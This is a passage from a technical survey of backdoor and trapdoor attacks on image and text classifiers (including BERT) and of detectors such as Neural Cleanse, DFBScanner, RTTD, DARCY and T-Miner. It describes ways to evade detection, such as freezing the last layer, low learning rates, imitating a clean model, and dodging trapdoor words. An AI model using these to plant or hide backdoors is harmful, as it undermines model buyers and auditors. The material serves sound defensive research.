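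The table shows how often this improved attack's trigger still worked after each defence, with 0.6% of the training pictures poisoned. Without a defence, a nearly identical attack with 0.5% of the pictures poisoned worked 77% to 86% of the time, depending on the number of targets.

| Defence | What it looks for | 2 targets | 8 targets | 10 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | An unusually small recovered trigger | 26.5% | 81.0% | 72.5% |
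| Fine-Pruning | Neurons that stay dormant on clean pictures | 42.5% | 64.9% | 50.9% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Training pictures that the model learns unusually fast | 77.1% | 62.6% | 61.7% |
| The Victim and the Beneficiary | Training pictures that the model learns unusually fast | 37.5% | 88.0% | 84.8% |
| IBD | Pictures whose label survives changes to the network's parameters | 18.8% | 66.0% | 67.5% |
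| SCALE-UP | Pictures whose label survives multiplying the pixel values | 85.1% | 74.7% | 66.5% |

With eight or ten targets, Neural Cleanse made little or no difference. With two, the average of 26.5% has a standard deviation of 27 points, which suggests that it removed the backdoor from some models and missed it in others. Wang, Tian and colleagues note that several defences occasionally succeeded with two targets. This may be because a trigger with two targets already sends about half the pictures to each, so the search has less to add than in an all-to-all attack.

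The defences also did better in some conditions than the table shows. With 0.2% of the pictures poisoned, Anti-Backdoor Learning kept the attack's success rate below 4% for every number of targets tested from two to ten. This may be because it selects 1% of the training pictures for the model to unlearn, five times as many as the attacker had poisoned. All these tests used models with ten labels. Wang, Tian and colleagues also attacked models with 100 and 200 labels but did not test defences on them, because Neural Cleanse would have needed too much computation.

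The researchers attribute the failures to how the attack works. In an ordinary backdoor, the trigger overrides whatever else is in the picture. With several target labels, the model has to recognise what the picture shows before it can choose the wrong label the attacker intended, so the backdoor is no longer easier to learn than the real task. With ten targets, the loss early in training was higher on poisoned pictures than on clean ones. The model's answer to a picture with the trigger also becomes less stable when the network is altered, and the backdoor uses many of the same neurons as normal recognition.

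This explanation doesn't apply to all-label trapdoors, because each trapdoor does override the picture. Wang, Tian and colleagues tested a similar case by repeating the One-to-N attack with 2, 5, 8 and 10 targets. With ten targets, every label had its own trigger, so those models are much closer to fully trapdoored ones than any All-to-X model is. After IBD, the One-to-N triggers worked less than 40% of the time at all four settings, while the All-to-X success rate rose from 5.9% with two targets to 72.5% with ten.

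A defence that checks whether something overrides the picture can therefore keep some of its effect when every label is infected. But the attack still works up to 40% of the time, and IBD can only examine pictures that someone supplies, so it doesn't help a buyer who has no stamped pictures. Wang, Tian and colleagues used only IBD for this comparison. Scanning the same One-to-N models with Neural Cleanse would have been a useful check on the result of Shan and colleagues.

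### A backdoor in every label without a fixed trigger

Like Neural Cleanse, SODA compares labels. It detects semantic backdoors, which respond to a whole category of pictures rather than to an added pattern. For example, a model with a semantic backdoor may classify photographs of fruit and vegetables as horses. SODA uses causal analysis to score each label and then looks for outliers among the scores.

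In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) considered a consumer protection authority that poses as an ordinary customer of a training service and checks the model it receives. They suggested that an attacker might defeat SODA by infecting every label. To test this, they infected all ten labels of CIFAR-10 models, using a different category of unrelated pictures for each label. They used both normal training and adversarial training, in which the trainer alters the pictures slightly to make the model more resistant to small changes.

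They ran SODA on 14 infected and 14 clean models of each type. Their measure is Youden's J, which is the share of infected models the detector flags plus the share of clean models it passes, minus 1. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0 on average. The table also gives the number of correct verdicts for each score.

| Training | J with one infected label | Correct verdicts | J with ten infected labels | Correct verdicts |
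|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.07 | 15 of 28 | 0.14 | 16 of 28 |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 23 of 28 | 0.21 | 17 of 28 |

The evidence that infecting every label hurts SODA comes only from the models with adversarial training. On normally trained models, SODA was already close to guessing with one infected label, so its performance could hardly drop. On adversarially trained models, it gave six fewer correct verdicts when all ten labels were infected. The clean models were the same in both tests, so the six are presumably infected models that SODA no longer flagged. Berta and colleagues calculate that guessing would get at least 17 of 28 verdicts right about 17% of the time.

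This supports Shan and colleagues' argument about comparing labels, using a different detector and a different kind of backdoor. These backdoors only partly resemble trapdoors, because every label is infected through its own set of inputs but there is no small pattern for a search to recover. Searching by pairs is not much use against them either. Berta and colleagues used K-Arm, a detector that searches for small triggers, on every pair of labels in models with one semantic backdoor. It scored 0.36 on the normally trained models and about zero on those with adversarial training.

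Berta and colleagues' detector, which compares a suspect model with clean reference models, distinguished the models with ten infected labels from the clean ones without error. They had expected this to be easier than finding a single infected label, because infecting more labels changes the model more.

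## Judging a model without comparing its labels

If every label in a model may carry a trigger, someone scanning the model needs a baseline from outside it. They can use other models known to be clean, use a score whose normal range is the same for every model, or have part of the training repeated elsewhere. They can also repair every label without first deciding whether the model contains triggers. Nobody seems to have published a test of these methods on the all-label trapdoors of Shan and colleagues. Researchers have tried some of the methods on all-to-all attacks and on models with a backdoor in every label, and the claims below about trapdoors are inferences from those results.

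### Clean models as the yardstick

In the ten-label example, pattern sizes ran from 76 to 112 in the clean model and from 15 to 24 in the fully infected one, and the anomaly index did not detect the infection. Someone who also has the clean model can measure each suspect size against the clean median of 94 and scaled MAD of 14.8. The smallest infected pattern has an index of (94 − 15) / 14.8 = 5.3, and the largest has (94 − 24) / 14.8 = 4.7, so all ten are far above the threshold of 2. The number of infected labels no longer matters, because the suspect model contributes nothing to the median or the MAD.

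A defender with several clean models could compare the trigger size for each label with the sizes for the same label in those models. Some labels naturally need only a small trigger, so a size of 70 could be ordinary for one label and suspicious for another.

This test should detect all-label trapdoors if the searches find them, since a trapdoor made of five faint squares on a handwritten digit has a norm of at most 4.5. An all-to-all attack would probably go undetected, because the patterns recovered from it should be about as large as those from a clean model.

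The reference models have to resemble the suspect model in everything except the backdoor. Suppose the suspect model is clean, but the vendor trained it in a way that halves the size of every pattern, so the sizes run from 38 to 56. The labels' indices would then be between 2.6 and 3.8, and the scanner would flag all ten labels, as in a model full of trapdoors.

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own detector with seven published ones on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models. Yu and colleagues found that the thresholds of Neural Cleanse and two other detectors were no longer the best choice once the architecture or the dataset changed, so they reset the thresholds for each combination. BARBIE, a detector that sets its limits for normal behaviour from clean models, caught 88% of the backdoored models but also flagged 59% of the clean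 ones. Yu and colleagues think this was mainly because they had trained their clean models from scratch with different random seeds. If so, clean models can differ enough from one another to make a limit drawn from a small sample of them unreliable.

Clean models are also hard to get. In *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) assume that a buyer has no clean model for her task, because otherwise she would use it. That is a good argument about buyers, but it doesn't apply to a regulator who checks other people's models. It also doesn't apply to an attacker, who has to fool the deployed model and gains little from a clean one, since adversarial examples computed on the clean model rarely transfer.

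Li and colleagues also provide a rare test of calibration on models in which every label is a target. They work on spiking networks, whose neurons send discrete pulses instead of continuous values. For each label, their detector searches for the artificial input that favours that label over all others by the widest margin, measured by the charge that builds up in the output neurons. Normally, it then checks whether the largest margin is an outlier among the rest. This check still compares labels, and it examines only the most suspicious one. For attacks with many targets, they propose instead setting the threshold from additional knowledge about normal models.

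Li and colleagues computed the margins for ten clean models and ten with an all-to-all attack, all trained to recognise 11 hand gestures. The area under the detector's ROC curve was 0.84, so a randomly chosen infected label had a larger margin than a randomly chosen clean one about 84% of the time. They find this result impressive because the attack was weak, with a success rate of only 64%. However, this measure averages over all thresholds, so it doesn't show how well a threshold chosen in advance would work on new models.

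A rough calculation suggests that the method could still be useful. If both sets of margins were normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that flagged 5% of clean labels would catch about 40% of infected ones. That is poor for judging a single label, but a fully infected model with 11 labels would average four or five flags, compared with about one flag for every two clean models. The scanner has more evidence about the model as a whole when every label is infected, provided that she doesn't base her threshold on that model's own labels.

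### A score with one threshold for all models

In their work on two-label models and multiple attacks, Xiang and colleagues proposed expected transferability for defenders who have neither the training set nor clean reference models for the same task. The method uses the fact that a trigger works on many pictures, whereas an ordinary adversarial change is usually tailored to one.

Suppose a model has two labels, and the scanner wants to know whether a trigger turns the first into the second. She takes a picture X with the first label and finds the smallest change that makes the model give it the second. She then checks whether the same change works on another picture Y with the first label. Expected transferability, or ET, is the probability that the change works on Y when X and Y are chosen at random. She estimates it by repeating the procedure on many pairs.

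The natural threshold is one half. For any pair, the scanner can compute a change for each picture and try it on the other. Let B be the probability that both changes work on the other picture, and N the probability that neither does. In the remaining pairs, exactly one works, which has probability 1 − B − N. Since X and Y are interchangeable, each direction succeeds with probability ET, and adding the two directions gives

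2 · ET = 2B + (1 − B − N)

ET = ½ + ½ · (B − N)

ET is therefore above one half exactly when pairs in which both changes work outnumber pairs in which both fail. If a trigger makes both changes work in 90% of pairs and neither in 4%, ET is 0.93. If tailored changes both work in 10% of pairs and both fail in 60%, ET is 0.25.

The formula is true of any model, but using it as a test requires two assumptions. The first is that in a clean model, changes found for single pictures fail in both directions more often than they succeed in both. This may not hold if one label is easy to turn into another, or if a universal perturbation is the smallest change for many pictures. The second is that in an infected model, the search finds the trigger or something that acts like it. For a given picture, an ordinary adversarial change may be smaller than the trigger, and it would not carry over to other pictures.

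Xiang and colleagues report that the same threshold worked across different classification tasks, attack configurations and trigger inversion methods. They also say that the approach applies to models with more than two labels and several attacks. A shared threshold is more plausible for a probability than for a pattern size, because a probability always lies between 0 and 1, regardless of image size.

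Each score depends only on how changes carry over between pictures, so the share of infected labels doesn't enter the calculation. The test should therefore work on all-label trapdoors, especially since they are designed to attract searches for small changes. It also looks promising for all-to-all attacks if the scanner tests each original label separately. For example, the trigger sends every 3 to 4, so a change that includes it should carry over from one 3 to another. Both predictions assume that a search run on a single picture finds the planted trigger, which is least certain when the model has many natural weak spots.

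### Training a classifier to recognise infected models

Another approach treats each whole model as one example to classify. In 2020, Kolouri and colleagues introduced Universal Litmus Patterns, which are artificial images that a defender feeds to a suspect model. The defender first collects many clean and backdoored models, then optimises the images together with a classifier that learns to tell the two kinds of model apart by their outputs. Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), published in 2021, is a similar detector, and it missed Hou and colleagues' attack with five targets.

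The main drawback of Universal Litmus Patterns is the collection of models it requires. According to Berta and colleagues, it needs more than 1,000 models to work well and assumes that their backdoors use the same trigger as the suspect's. When they tried it with 90 clean models and 90 backdoored ones whose triggers did not match those in the models under test, its Youden's J was 0.28, where a perfect detector scores 1. They acknowledge that its developers did not have these conditions in mind, so we can infer little from the score about how well the method would detect a familiar patch.

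A classifier of this kind doesn't need most labels to be clean, but its training examples must include something like the infection it is meant to detect. Someone scanning models could include fully trapdoored ones among those examples. It is an open question whether the classifier would then recognise other trapdoors, with squares in new positions.

### The mystery shopper's reference models

Berta and colleagues need fewer models because their consumer protection authority chooses the task, training data, architecture and training recipe. An honest provider can choose little besides the random seed, so the authority can train close reference models itself. In the experiments, it trains 14 clean models with different seeds and 14 with backdoors of its own choosing, then orders a model from the provider.

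To compare two models, the authority shows both of them the same set of pictures. For each picture it takes the two lists of label scores, z₁ and z₂, before the network turns them into probabilities, and computes

distance = 1 − (z₁ · z₂) / (|z₁| |z₂|)

The distance between the models is the standard deviation of these distances over all the pictures. The suspect's score is its median distance from the clean models. The authority picks the threshold that best separates its own clean and backdoored models, and declares the suspect infected if the score exceeds it.

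The choice of pictures matters. The authority can use ordinary test or training pictures, random noise, or adversarial versions of the test pictures. It can also generate pictures that the suspect model confidently assigns to a label, even though the model's internal representations of them differ from those of real examples. For a model that had learned to classify fruit and vegetables as horses, this method produced fruit-like pictures for "horse".

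The table shows Youden's J for CIFAR-10 models with one and with ten infected labels.

| Pictures used | Normal training, one label | Normal training, ten labels | Adversarial training, one label | Adversarial training, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test pictures | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial pictures | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Generated pictures | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
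| Training pictures | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

When the infected models had a backdoor in every label, the method judged all 28 models correctly with every kind of picture except noise. Because the sample is small, Berta and colleagues calculate that the true J could be as low as 0.80. They also set each threshold using models infected in the same way as the suspect. This matching is probably not essential, because a threshold low enough to catch a model with one infected label should also catch a model that has moved further from the clean ones.

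The method was less reliable on other tasks. With faces of 100 people and one infected label, J was 0.71 at best using training pictures, and only 0.07 with generated pictures. Berta and colleagues suspect this may be because the face models had no adversarial training. The result matters for trapdoors because face recognition is one of the tasks Shan and colleagues set out to protect.

A provider who knows the method can try to defeat it by first training a clean model, then training the backdoored model to imitate the clean model's scores on ordinary pictures. Test pictures then become less useful for detection, and generated pictures work better than they do. In a mixed collection that included such attacks, J was 0.72 with generated pictures and 0.48 with test pictures, even though the authority had 180 models to learn from. These attacks infected one label each, so it is unclear how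 well a provider could disguise ten infected labels.

The method would probably detect all-label trapdoors. Adversarial pictures should be especially useful, because a search for one on the trapdoored model tends to end near a trapdoor, and a clean model should not react to the resulting picture in the same way. However, the semantic backdoors in these tests taught the model whole categories of new pictures, and trapdoors made of a few faint squares might change its scores on ordinary pictures much less.

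A full test takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model. The authority does this once and can reuse the threshold as long as the task stays secret. But it cannot test a service that trains on the provider's private data, and a provider who saves money by training for too few rounds may also fail the test. Berta and colleagues don't consider that a serious flaw, since such a provider is cheating the customer too. Still, because undertraining can also produce a large distance, a large distance is evidence of a departure from the training recipe and not specifically of a backdoor.

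### Reading the last layer's weights

DFBScanner, the detector developed by Yu and colleagues, examines the weights of a network's last layer and doesn't run the model at all. The last layer receives a list of features f(x) for each picture and computes the score of label i as

zᵢ = wᵢ · f(x) + bᵢ

where wᵢ is the label's list of weights and bᵢ a constant called the bias. When the model trains on a stamped picture whose assigned label is t, each step changes wₜ in proportion to (1 − p) · f(x) and bₜ in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model currently gives to t. At first p is small, so the steps are large and push the target label's score up.

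A backdoor's effect on the target label's weights and bias depends on the network and the trigger. In some models the target label has unusually high average weights, in others it has a high bias, and in others only the spread of its weights is unusual. An earlier detector, DQ, used the average weight alone and caught 64% of the backdoored models in the comparison. DFBScanner therefore starts with 62 measures of each label's weights and bias and keeps the combination that works best for each architecture and dataset.

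Yu and colleagues used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose DFBScanner's measures and thresholds. They averaged the clean models' results into a profile with one score per label. To scan a model, DFBScanner computes the same kind of profile and flags the model if the cosine similarity between the two profiles is too low. It then names the label with the highest score as the target. A scan takes about a millisecond on an ordinary processor and needs no pictures.

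DFBScanner detected 97.2% of 4,320 backdoored models with one target label and wrongly flagged 4.2% of 382 clean models. The false-alarm rate of 0.95% in the paper's abstract comes from a smaller test with 210 clean models. DFBScanner also flagged all 120 models that Yu and colleagues trained with all-to-all attacks, using ten kinds of trigger and six architectures on CIFAR-10 and road signs.

On CIFAR-10, all-to-all models were easier to detect than models with one target. With two of the six architectures, DFBScanner caught only 66% and 80% of the one-target models but every all-to-all model. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the anomalies that an all-to-all attack leaves in the weights of every label. However, these results show only whether DFBScanner recognized that a model had a backdoor. The step that names a target returns only one label, so it would not list all the infected ones.

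This success may not extend to all-label trapdoors. Many of the 62 measures express how far a label lies from the average of the model's other labels. If planting the triggers changed all labels in the same way, these measures would stay the same, as the anomaly index does. The all-to-all attacks evidently changed the labels unevenly enough to distort the profile. Trapdoor training gives every label its own trigger of the same kind, so its effects could be more even.

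An owner or attacker can also avoid leaving traces in the last layer by training a clean model, freezing its last layer, and retraining the rest with stamped pictures. This reduced detection to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on road signs, but it also lowered normal accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points and attack success by 8 to 9 points. A milder version, which penalises differences between labels in the last layer during training, still left more than half of the models detectable. For an owner whose trapdoors otherwise lower accuracy by about one point, the extra loss from freezing the layer would be noticeable.

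Someone without reference models can compare a batch of downloaded models with one another. For each combination of architecture and dataset, Yu and colleagues mixed their clean models with one, two or three backdoored ones and looked for models whose profiles were unlike the others. They found 18 of 18, 35 of 36 and 51 of 54 backdoored models, respectively, with at most one false alarm among the 382 clean ones. This version still assumes a clean majority, but of models rather than labels. One fully infected model should therefore stand out in a clean batch, but if most vendors protected their models with trapdoors, the clean models would be the outliers.

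### Repeating part of the training

A client who outsources training can check the work while it is in progress. RTTD, a method by Jia and colleagues, divides the training into short runs. One cloud provider, the primary server, carries out every run. For some runs, the client also sends the same starting model, data and instructions to several other providers and compares the resulting models.

Honest providers' models should differ only by chance, for instance because the training pictures came in a different order. A provider planting a backdoor has to teach the model something extra, which moves it further from the honest models. The client computes the distance between every pair of returned models and looks for the most tightly packed group of distances, which she assumes are those between honest models. She then tests statistically whether the primary server's distances belong to that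 group.

The preferred distance, Zest, compares models' behaviour instead of their weights. It hides random parts of some reference pictures, records how each model's answers change, and summarises which parts matter to which label. Distances between weights take less computation, but an attacker can make them misleading by training with a low learning rate, which makes smaller adjustments at each step. Low learning rates also help attackers evade Neural Cleanse, which missed half of the backdoored models when the rate for stamped pictures was a hundredth of the normal one.

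In the main tests, eight of the 16 servers were malicious, and each planted a backdoor in a different way. Over 15 runs, RTTD judged 239 of the 240 servers correctly and wrongly flagged one honest server as malicious. The statistical test needs about six honest servers, and it assumes that the malicious ones neither cooperate nor plant the same backdoor. With five servers, Jia and colleagues had to switch to a test based on the MAD, whose cut-off they admit was arbitrary.

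If the client repeats m runs of k steps each on n − 1 additional servers, she pays for m · k · (n − 1) extra training steps. A full CIFAR-10 training in these experiments had 45 runs of 2,000 steps. Repeating one run on 15 other servers takes 30,000 steps, a third of the original training. If an attacker could plant a backdoor in a single step, checking one run would have only a 1 in 45 chance of catching it, and checking all 45 would take 15 times as many steps as the original training. The chance should be higher in practice, because a backdoor tends to fade unless the attacker keeps reinforcing it.

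Jia and colleagues report no test of RTTD on models with many infected labels, but the method doesn't examine individual labels, so there is no obvious reason for it to fail. Trapdoor training adds a term to the loss for every label except the picture's own, which should pull a model further from honest training than one backdoor does. However, only the client can use RTTD, and only during training. A buyer of a finished model, or an attacker studying one, can't use it because they have no training to repeat. And if an honest server continues training a model that already has a backdoor, RTTD correctly finds that the server trained honestly, but the backdoor remains.

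### Inspecting or repairing every label

Another option is to look at each recovered trigger, without any formal test. TABOR, a variant of Neural Cleanse that Jia and colleagues describe, builds some of a human inspector's judgement into the search. It penalises patterns that are large or scattered, or that cover important parts of the picture, on the assumption that a real trigger is a geometric shape or symbol in a corner. This suits a sticker, but it could make trapdoors harder to find, because the penalty on scattered patterns would steer the search away from five squares at random positions. TABOR still uses the MAD to compare labels at the end, so it would also have trouble with a fully infected model.

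Someone who knows how Shan and colleagues design their trapdoors has an advantage over such a rule, because they can brighten the faint patterns and check whether a few small squares appear for many labels.

Repairing every label removes the need to judge the patterns. The scanner runs the search for each label and makes the model unlearn every trigger the search returns. Wang and colleagues did this to a road-sign model with all 43 labels infected, and the average attack success rate fell to 2.83%. This is the most encouraging result for a buyer, because the anomaly index is useless on that model.

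The triggers in that model came from simulated attacks, but each label had its own trigger, as in a model with all-label trapdoors. Repair would probably work on trapdoors too if the searches find them. Repair would be less reliable against an all-to-all attack, because the pattern recovered for a label may have little to do with the attacker's trigger.

Li and colleagues tried a repair that doesn't require recovering the trigger. They limited the strength of signals between the early layers of a spiking network, on the theory that a backdoor depends on unusually strong ones, and used a small set of unlabelled pictures to choose the limits. This cut the attack success rate on their all-to-all models from 64% to 16%. However, the same treatment reduced the accuracy of clean gesture-recognition models from 97.7% to 72.5%. In ordinary attacks, they recovered most of this loss by sending only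 pictures with the suspected target label through the repaired model, but that doesn't help when every label is a target.

A buyer who repairs every label may remove protection that she paid for. Once the model has unlearned the trapdoors, attackers' searches no longer lead to them, so the owner's detector rarely flags an attack.

### Telling a trapdoor from an attacker's backdoor

All of these methods measure what training has done to a model. An owner and an attacker both train a model to give a chosen label to stamped pictures, and they can use the same pictures, squares and settings. If an attacker repeated the owner's training exactly, down to the random seed, she could end up with identical weights, and any calculation would then give the same answer for both models. A set of faint squares for every label might suggest an owner who had read Shan and colleagues, but an attacker could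 copy that design to look innocent.

Trapdoors differ from backdoors in the records of who planted the triggers and who agreed to them. When a client orders training, the agreed recipe can serve as the record. If she asks for particular trapdoors, her reference models and the models from honest servers should include them. A provider who plants only those trapdoors should then pass. Planting the same triggers without her agreement would count as a departure from the recipe.

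The buyer of a finished model would need a list of triggers from the vendor to check against the patterns she recovers. The vendor has good reason to keep the list secret, because anyone with both the list and the model can compute the signatures and design attacks that avoid the alarm. A match also doesn't prove that a label has no other trigger. A single search may find only one of several, so an attacker with access to the vendor's training could hide another trigger behind a declared trapdoor. The buyer would have to unlearn the declared trigger on a copy of the model and search again. She would then need to know how large the next pattern should be in a clean model to decide whether it was suspiciously small.

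## Trapdoors in text classifiers and how to scan for them

Text classifiers, which assign labels such as "positive" and "negative" to writing, can carry trapdoors too. DARCY, a defence by Le and colleagues against one kind of attack, the universal trigger, uses words as its trapdoor triggers instead of faint squares, with different words for each label.

### Universal triggers

A universal trigger is a short phrase that makes a classifier give one label to most texts that contain it. An attacker finds the phrase by searching a trained classifier, rather than planting it. The search is similar to the search for an adversarial example, except that one phrase works on many texts. In an example from Le and colleagues, adding "zoning zoombie" to the start of the review "this movie is awesome" changes the classifier's label from positive to negative.

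Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, introduced the search. It uses the fact that a classifier turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The attacker chooses a length for the phrase, starts with a filler such as "the the the", and adds it to a batch of positive reviews. She then calculates how the loss for the label "negative" would change if she replaced one of the filler words. If the current word has embedding e and a possible replacement has embedding e′, the change in the loss is approximately

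(e′ − e) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the current word's embedding, averaged over the batch. This takes one multiplication of two lists per word, so she can check the whole vocabulary without running the classifier on every option. She keeps the few words with the lowest values, tests combinations of them on the batch, and repeats until the phrase stops improving.

On film reviews, the search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. One word cut it to 46%, and ten words cut it to 13%. Wallace and colleagues barred words that express an opinion, because otherwise the search could return "amazing".

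Le and colleagues got stronger results with two words, which cut the accuracy of a convolutional network (CNN) to between 0.2% and 2.8% on two collections of film reviews. One of their example triggers is "charming", so they may have been less strict about excluding opinion words, which would explain part of the difference.

Universal triggers often work on models other than the one used to find them, so many people can use a phrase that one person found. The phrases also tend to be nonsense, which *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) attributes to the search replacing each word separately. The paper also describes later work that generates all the words of a phrase together.

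### How DARCY plants its trapdoors

The owner chooses K trapdoor words for each label, using three criteria that Le and colleagues call fidelity, robustness and class-awareness.

Fidelity means that a word should already push texts away from the other labels. Write F*(x) for the output of the network's last layer on text x, and C for the average of these outputs over all texts with a given label. To protect label L, the owner looks for a word w that minimises

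Σ similarity(F*(w + x), C)

over texts x that don't belong to L and over the averages C of all the labels except L. "Awful" would make a poor trapdoor for "positive", because training would have to overcome its ordinary meaning.

Class-awareness requires trapdoor words that protect the same label to have similar embeddings, and words that protect different labels to have embeddings at least a set distance apart. If two similar words led to different labels, the classifier could confuse them and lose accuracy. Robustness requires more than one trapdoor word per label, so that an attacker who discovers one trapdoor may still fall into another.

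The owner first trains the classifier for one pass through the data, so that its outputs are meaningful. She then adds one word per label in each of K rounds. In each round, she takes words close to the label's existing trapdoors, drops any that are close to another label's, picks about 300 of the rest at random, and keeps the one with the best fidelity. Finding five words per label took 14 seconds for film reviews with two labels.

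Le and colleagues illustrate the next step with "queen gambit" as the trapdoor for "positive". The owner adds the phrase to negative reviews, labels the results positive, and does the same with other phrases for the other labels. She then trains the classifier to minimise

(loss on ordinary texts) + γ · (loss on texts with trapdoors)

which has the same form as the objective for image trapdoors, with γ in place of λ. She doesn't need to add the phrase to every text. Using 15% or less of the texts from the other labels generally worked well.

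Finally, she trains a second network to recognise attacks from the classifier's last-layer output, using ordinary texts and texts with trapdoors as examples. DARCY uses this one network for all trapdoors, whereas Shan and colleagues store a separate signature for each. A simpler check for the exact trapdoor words could miss attacks, because an attacker's search may end on words that are only close to them.

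The paper is not entirely clear about whether the K words form one phrase or K separate trapdoors. Its formula adds all of them to each text, but the experiments section describes five words as five trapdoors. The difference matters for scanning, because five words that each work alone are much easier to find than one five-word phrase.

### How well DARCY catches attacks

Le and colleagues tested DARCY on four datasets: two of film reviews (Movie Reviews and SST), one of subjective and objective sentences, and AG News, which covers four news topics. They trained three classifiers on each dataset: a recurrent network (RNN), a CNN, and BERT, a much larger network pretrained on general text.

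Against an attacker who didn't know about the trapdoors, DARCY with five trapdoors per label caught between 95.4% and 100% of attacks in the twelve combinations. Le and colleagues summarise the results as detection of up to 99% with under 2% false alarms in most cases. False alarms were under 2% in seven of the twelve combinations, but 11% for the CNN on AG News. They also write that false alarms averaged less than 1%, but their full results average 2.3% with one trapdoor per label and 3.1% with five. The trapdoors reduced accuracy on ordinary texts only slightly.

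In a simpler defence, the owner attacks her own unprotected model several times and trains a detector on the triggers she finds. This came close on three of the datasets, catching 87.5% to 99.6% of the same attacks, but it caught only 37% to 68% on SST. Le and colleagues think SST has more natural weak spots than a few searches can find.

The reason to use several trapdoors is to catch stronger attackers. One attacker suspects that the best candidate words may be trapdoors, so she ignores the top 20 at each step of the search. The table shows the percentage of her attacks that DARCY caught with one and with five trapdoors per label.

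| Dataset | RNN, one | RNN, five | CNN, one | CNN, five | BERT, one | BERT, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 50 | 88 | 47 | 86 | 51 | 85 |
| Subjectivity | 44 | 88 | 47 | 92 | 41 | 100 |
| SST | 40 | 89 | 20 | 72 | 2 | 89 |
| AG News | 88 | 100 | 86 | 100 | 41 | 94 |

The 88% for the RNN on AG News with one trapdoor is misleading, because that detector also flagged 80% of harmless texts.

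Another attacker knows that the model has trapdoors but can't see the detection network. She runs the universal trigger search ten times, treats the results as probable trapdoors, trains her own copy of the detector on them, and looks for triggers that her copy does not flag. With one trapdoor per label, this reduced detection to almost zero. With more than five, detection was about 90% in most cases, and with ten or more it was above 98%. If she also skipped the best candidates, the owner needed 15 to 30 trapdoors per label.

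An attacker who can read the detection network can search for triggers that fool the classifier and pass the detector at the same time. When Le and colleagues tested this attack, detection dropped sharply however many trapdoors they had planted. As with image trapdoors, the owner has to keep the detector secret.

Le and colleagues also tried to remove the trapdoors from the CNNs by pruning. Deleting the half of the parameters with the smallest values lowered the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false positives, by 30.5 points on average. Detection still had an average area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 93% on every dataset except SST.

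The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. On AG News, pruning ruined the classifier, leaving an F1 score of 11.9. On the subjectivity data, the F1 score was still 82.6 and the AUC was 99.4%, so the trapdoors survived in a usable model. On SST, the AUC fell to 50.3%, no better than guessing, while the F1 score was 66.6. An attacker might learn something from the pruned SST model, but her triggers would still have to work on the deployed one.

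### Why image scanners do not carry over

Le and colleagues expect backdoor scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS to fail on DARCY, because these scanners are for images and work poorly when most labels have trapdoors. Nobody seems to have tested this by running an image or text backdoor scanner on a model with DARCY's trapdoors.

Neural Cleanse's approach is hard to apply to text because it adjusts its mask gradually, and words can't be changed gradually. A scanner can instead adjust the embeddings, which are lists of ordinary numbers, but the search will usually end on a list that matches no word. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) report in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* that a classifier's behaviour on such lists is largely undefined, because it has only trained on real words. When they searched without any precautions, they found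 inputs with an extremely low loss on both clean and backdoored models. Trying every phrase is impractical because BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, which allows about 28 trillion three-token phrases.

Neural Cleanse also relies on trigger size, which is not very informative when triggers are phrases of one to three words. For example, if the shortest working phrases for the four AG News labels have one, two, two and two words, the median length is two. Three of the four lengths equal the median, so the median absolute deviation is zero. The anomaly index divides by this deviation, so it is undefined.

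A more basic problem is that clean text classifiers also have short triggers, whereas the patterns that work on clean image classifiers are normally large. Le and colleagues found two-word phrases that made undefended CNNs misclassify more than 97% of film reviews. Finding such an effective phrase is therefore only weak evidence that someone planted it.

Comparing labels doesn't help either. Three of the four datasets have only two labels, for which the anomaly index is always 0.67, and DARCY leaves no clean label in any of them.

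### Random phrases as the baseline

*T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) compares suspicious phrases with random ones. The scanner needs the classifier and its vocabulary but no real texts.

T-Miner tests one pair of labels at a time, for example whether a trigger turns negative reviews into positive ones. It makes up texts by picking words at random and records which label the classifier gives each of them. It then trains a second network to rewrite "negative" texts so that the classifier calls them positive. The loss for this network has three parts:

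(change to the text) + 0.5 · (failure to get the new label) + 0.03 · (variety of the added words)

The last part favours adding the same words to every text, as an attacker with a fixed trigger does. Without it, T-Miner missed 16 of 50 backdoored models.

T-Miner collects the words that the network adds and tries close alternatives to each. It keeps the phrases that change the label of at least 60% of a new set of made-up texts. Because natural universal triggers can also pass this test, it then compares the classifier's last hidden layer representations of these phrases with those of 1,000 random phrases that the classifier also assigns to the target label. It groups representations that lie close together and reports a backdoor if any suspicious phrase falls outside all the groups.

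In the main test, T-Miner flagged all 240 backdoored models and 3 of 240 clean ones. It seldom recovered a long trigger in full. For the trigger "white stuffed meatballs", it found only "stuffed", which it combined with other words into phrases such as "goto stuffed wonderful". The three false alarms were models trained on restaurant reviews, where "delicious gem phenomenal" worked so well as a trigger that T-Miner mistook it for a planted one. "Delicious" appeared in a fifth of the positive reviews, so training on them had much the same effect as planting the word as a trigger.

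Azizi and colleagues also planted ten triggers in each of 50 models, because they thought that many triggers might form their own group and stop looking unusual. T-Miner still detected every model. But all ten triggers in a model led to the same label, so the test didn't show whether T-Miner can handle many infected labels. Infecting the other labels should make little difference, because T-Miner judges each pair of labels separately and compares the results with those for random phrases.

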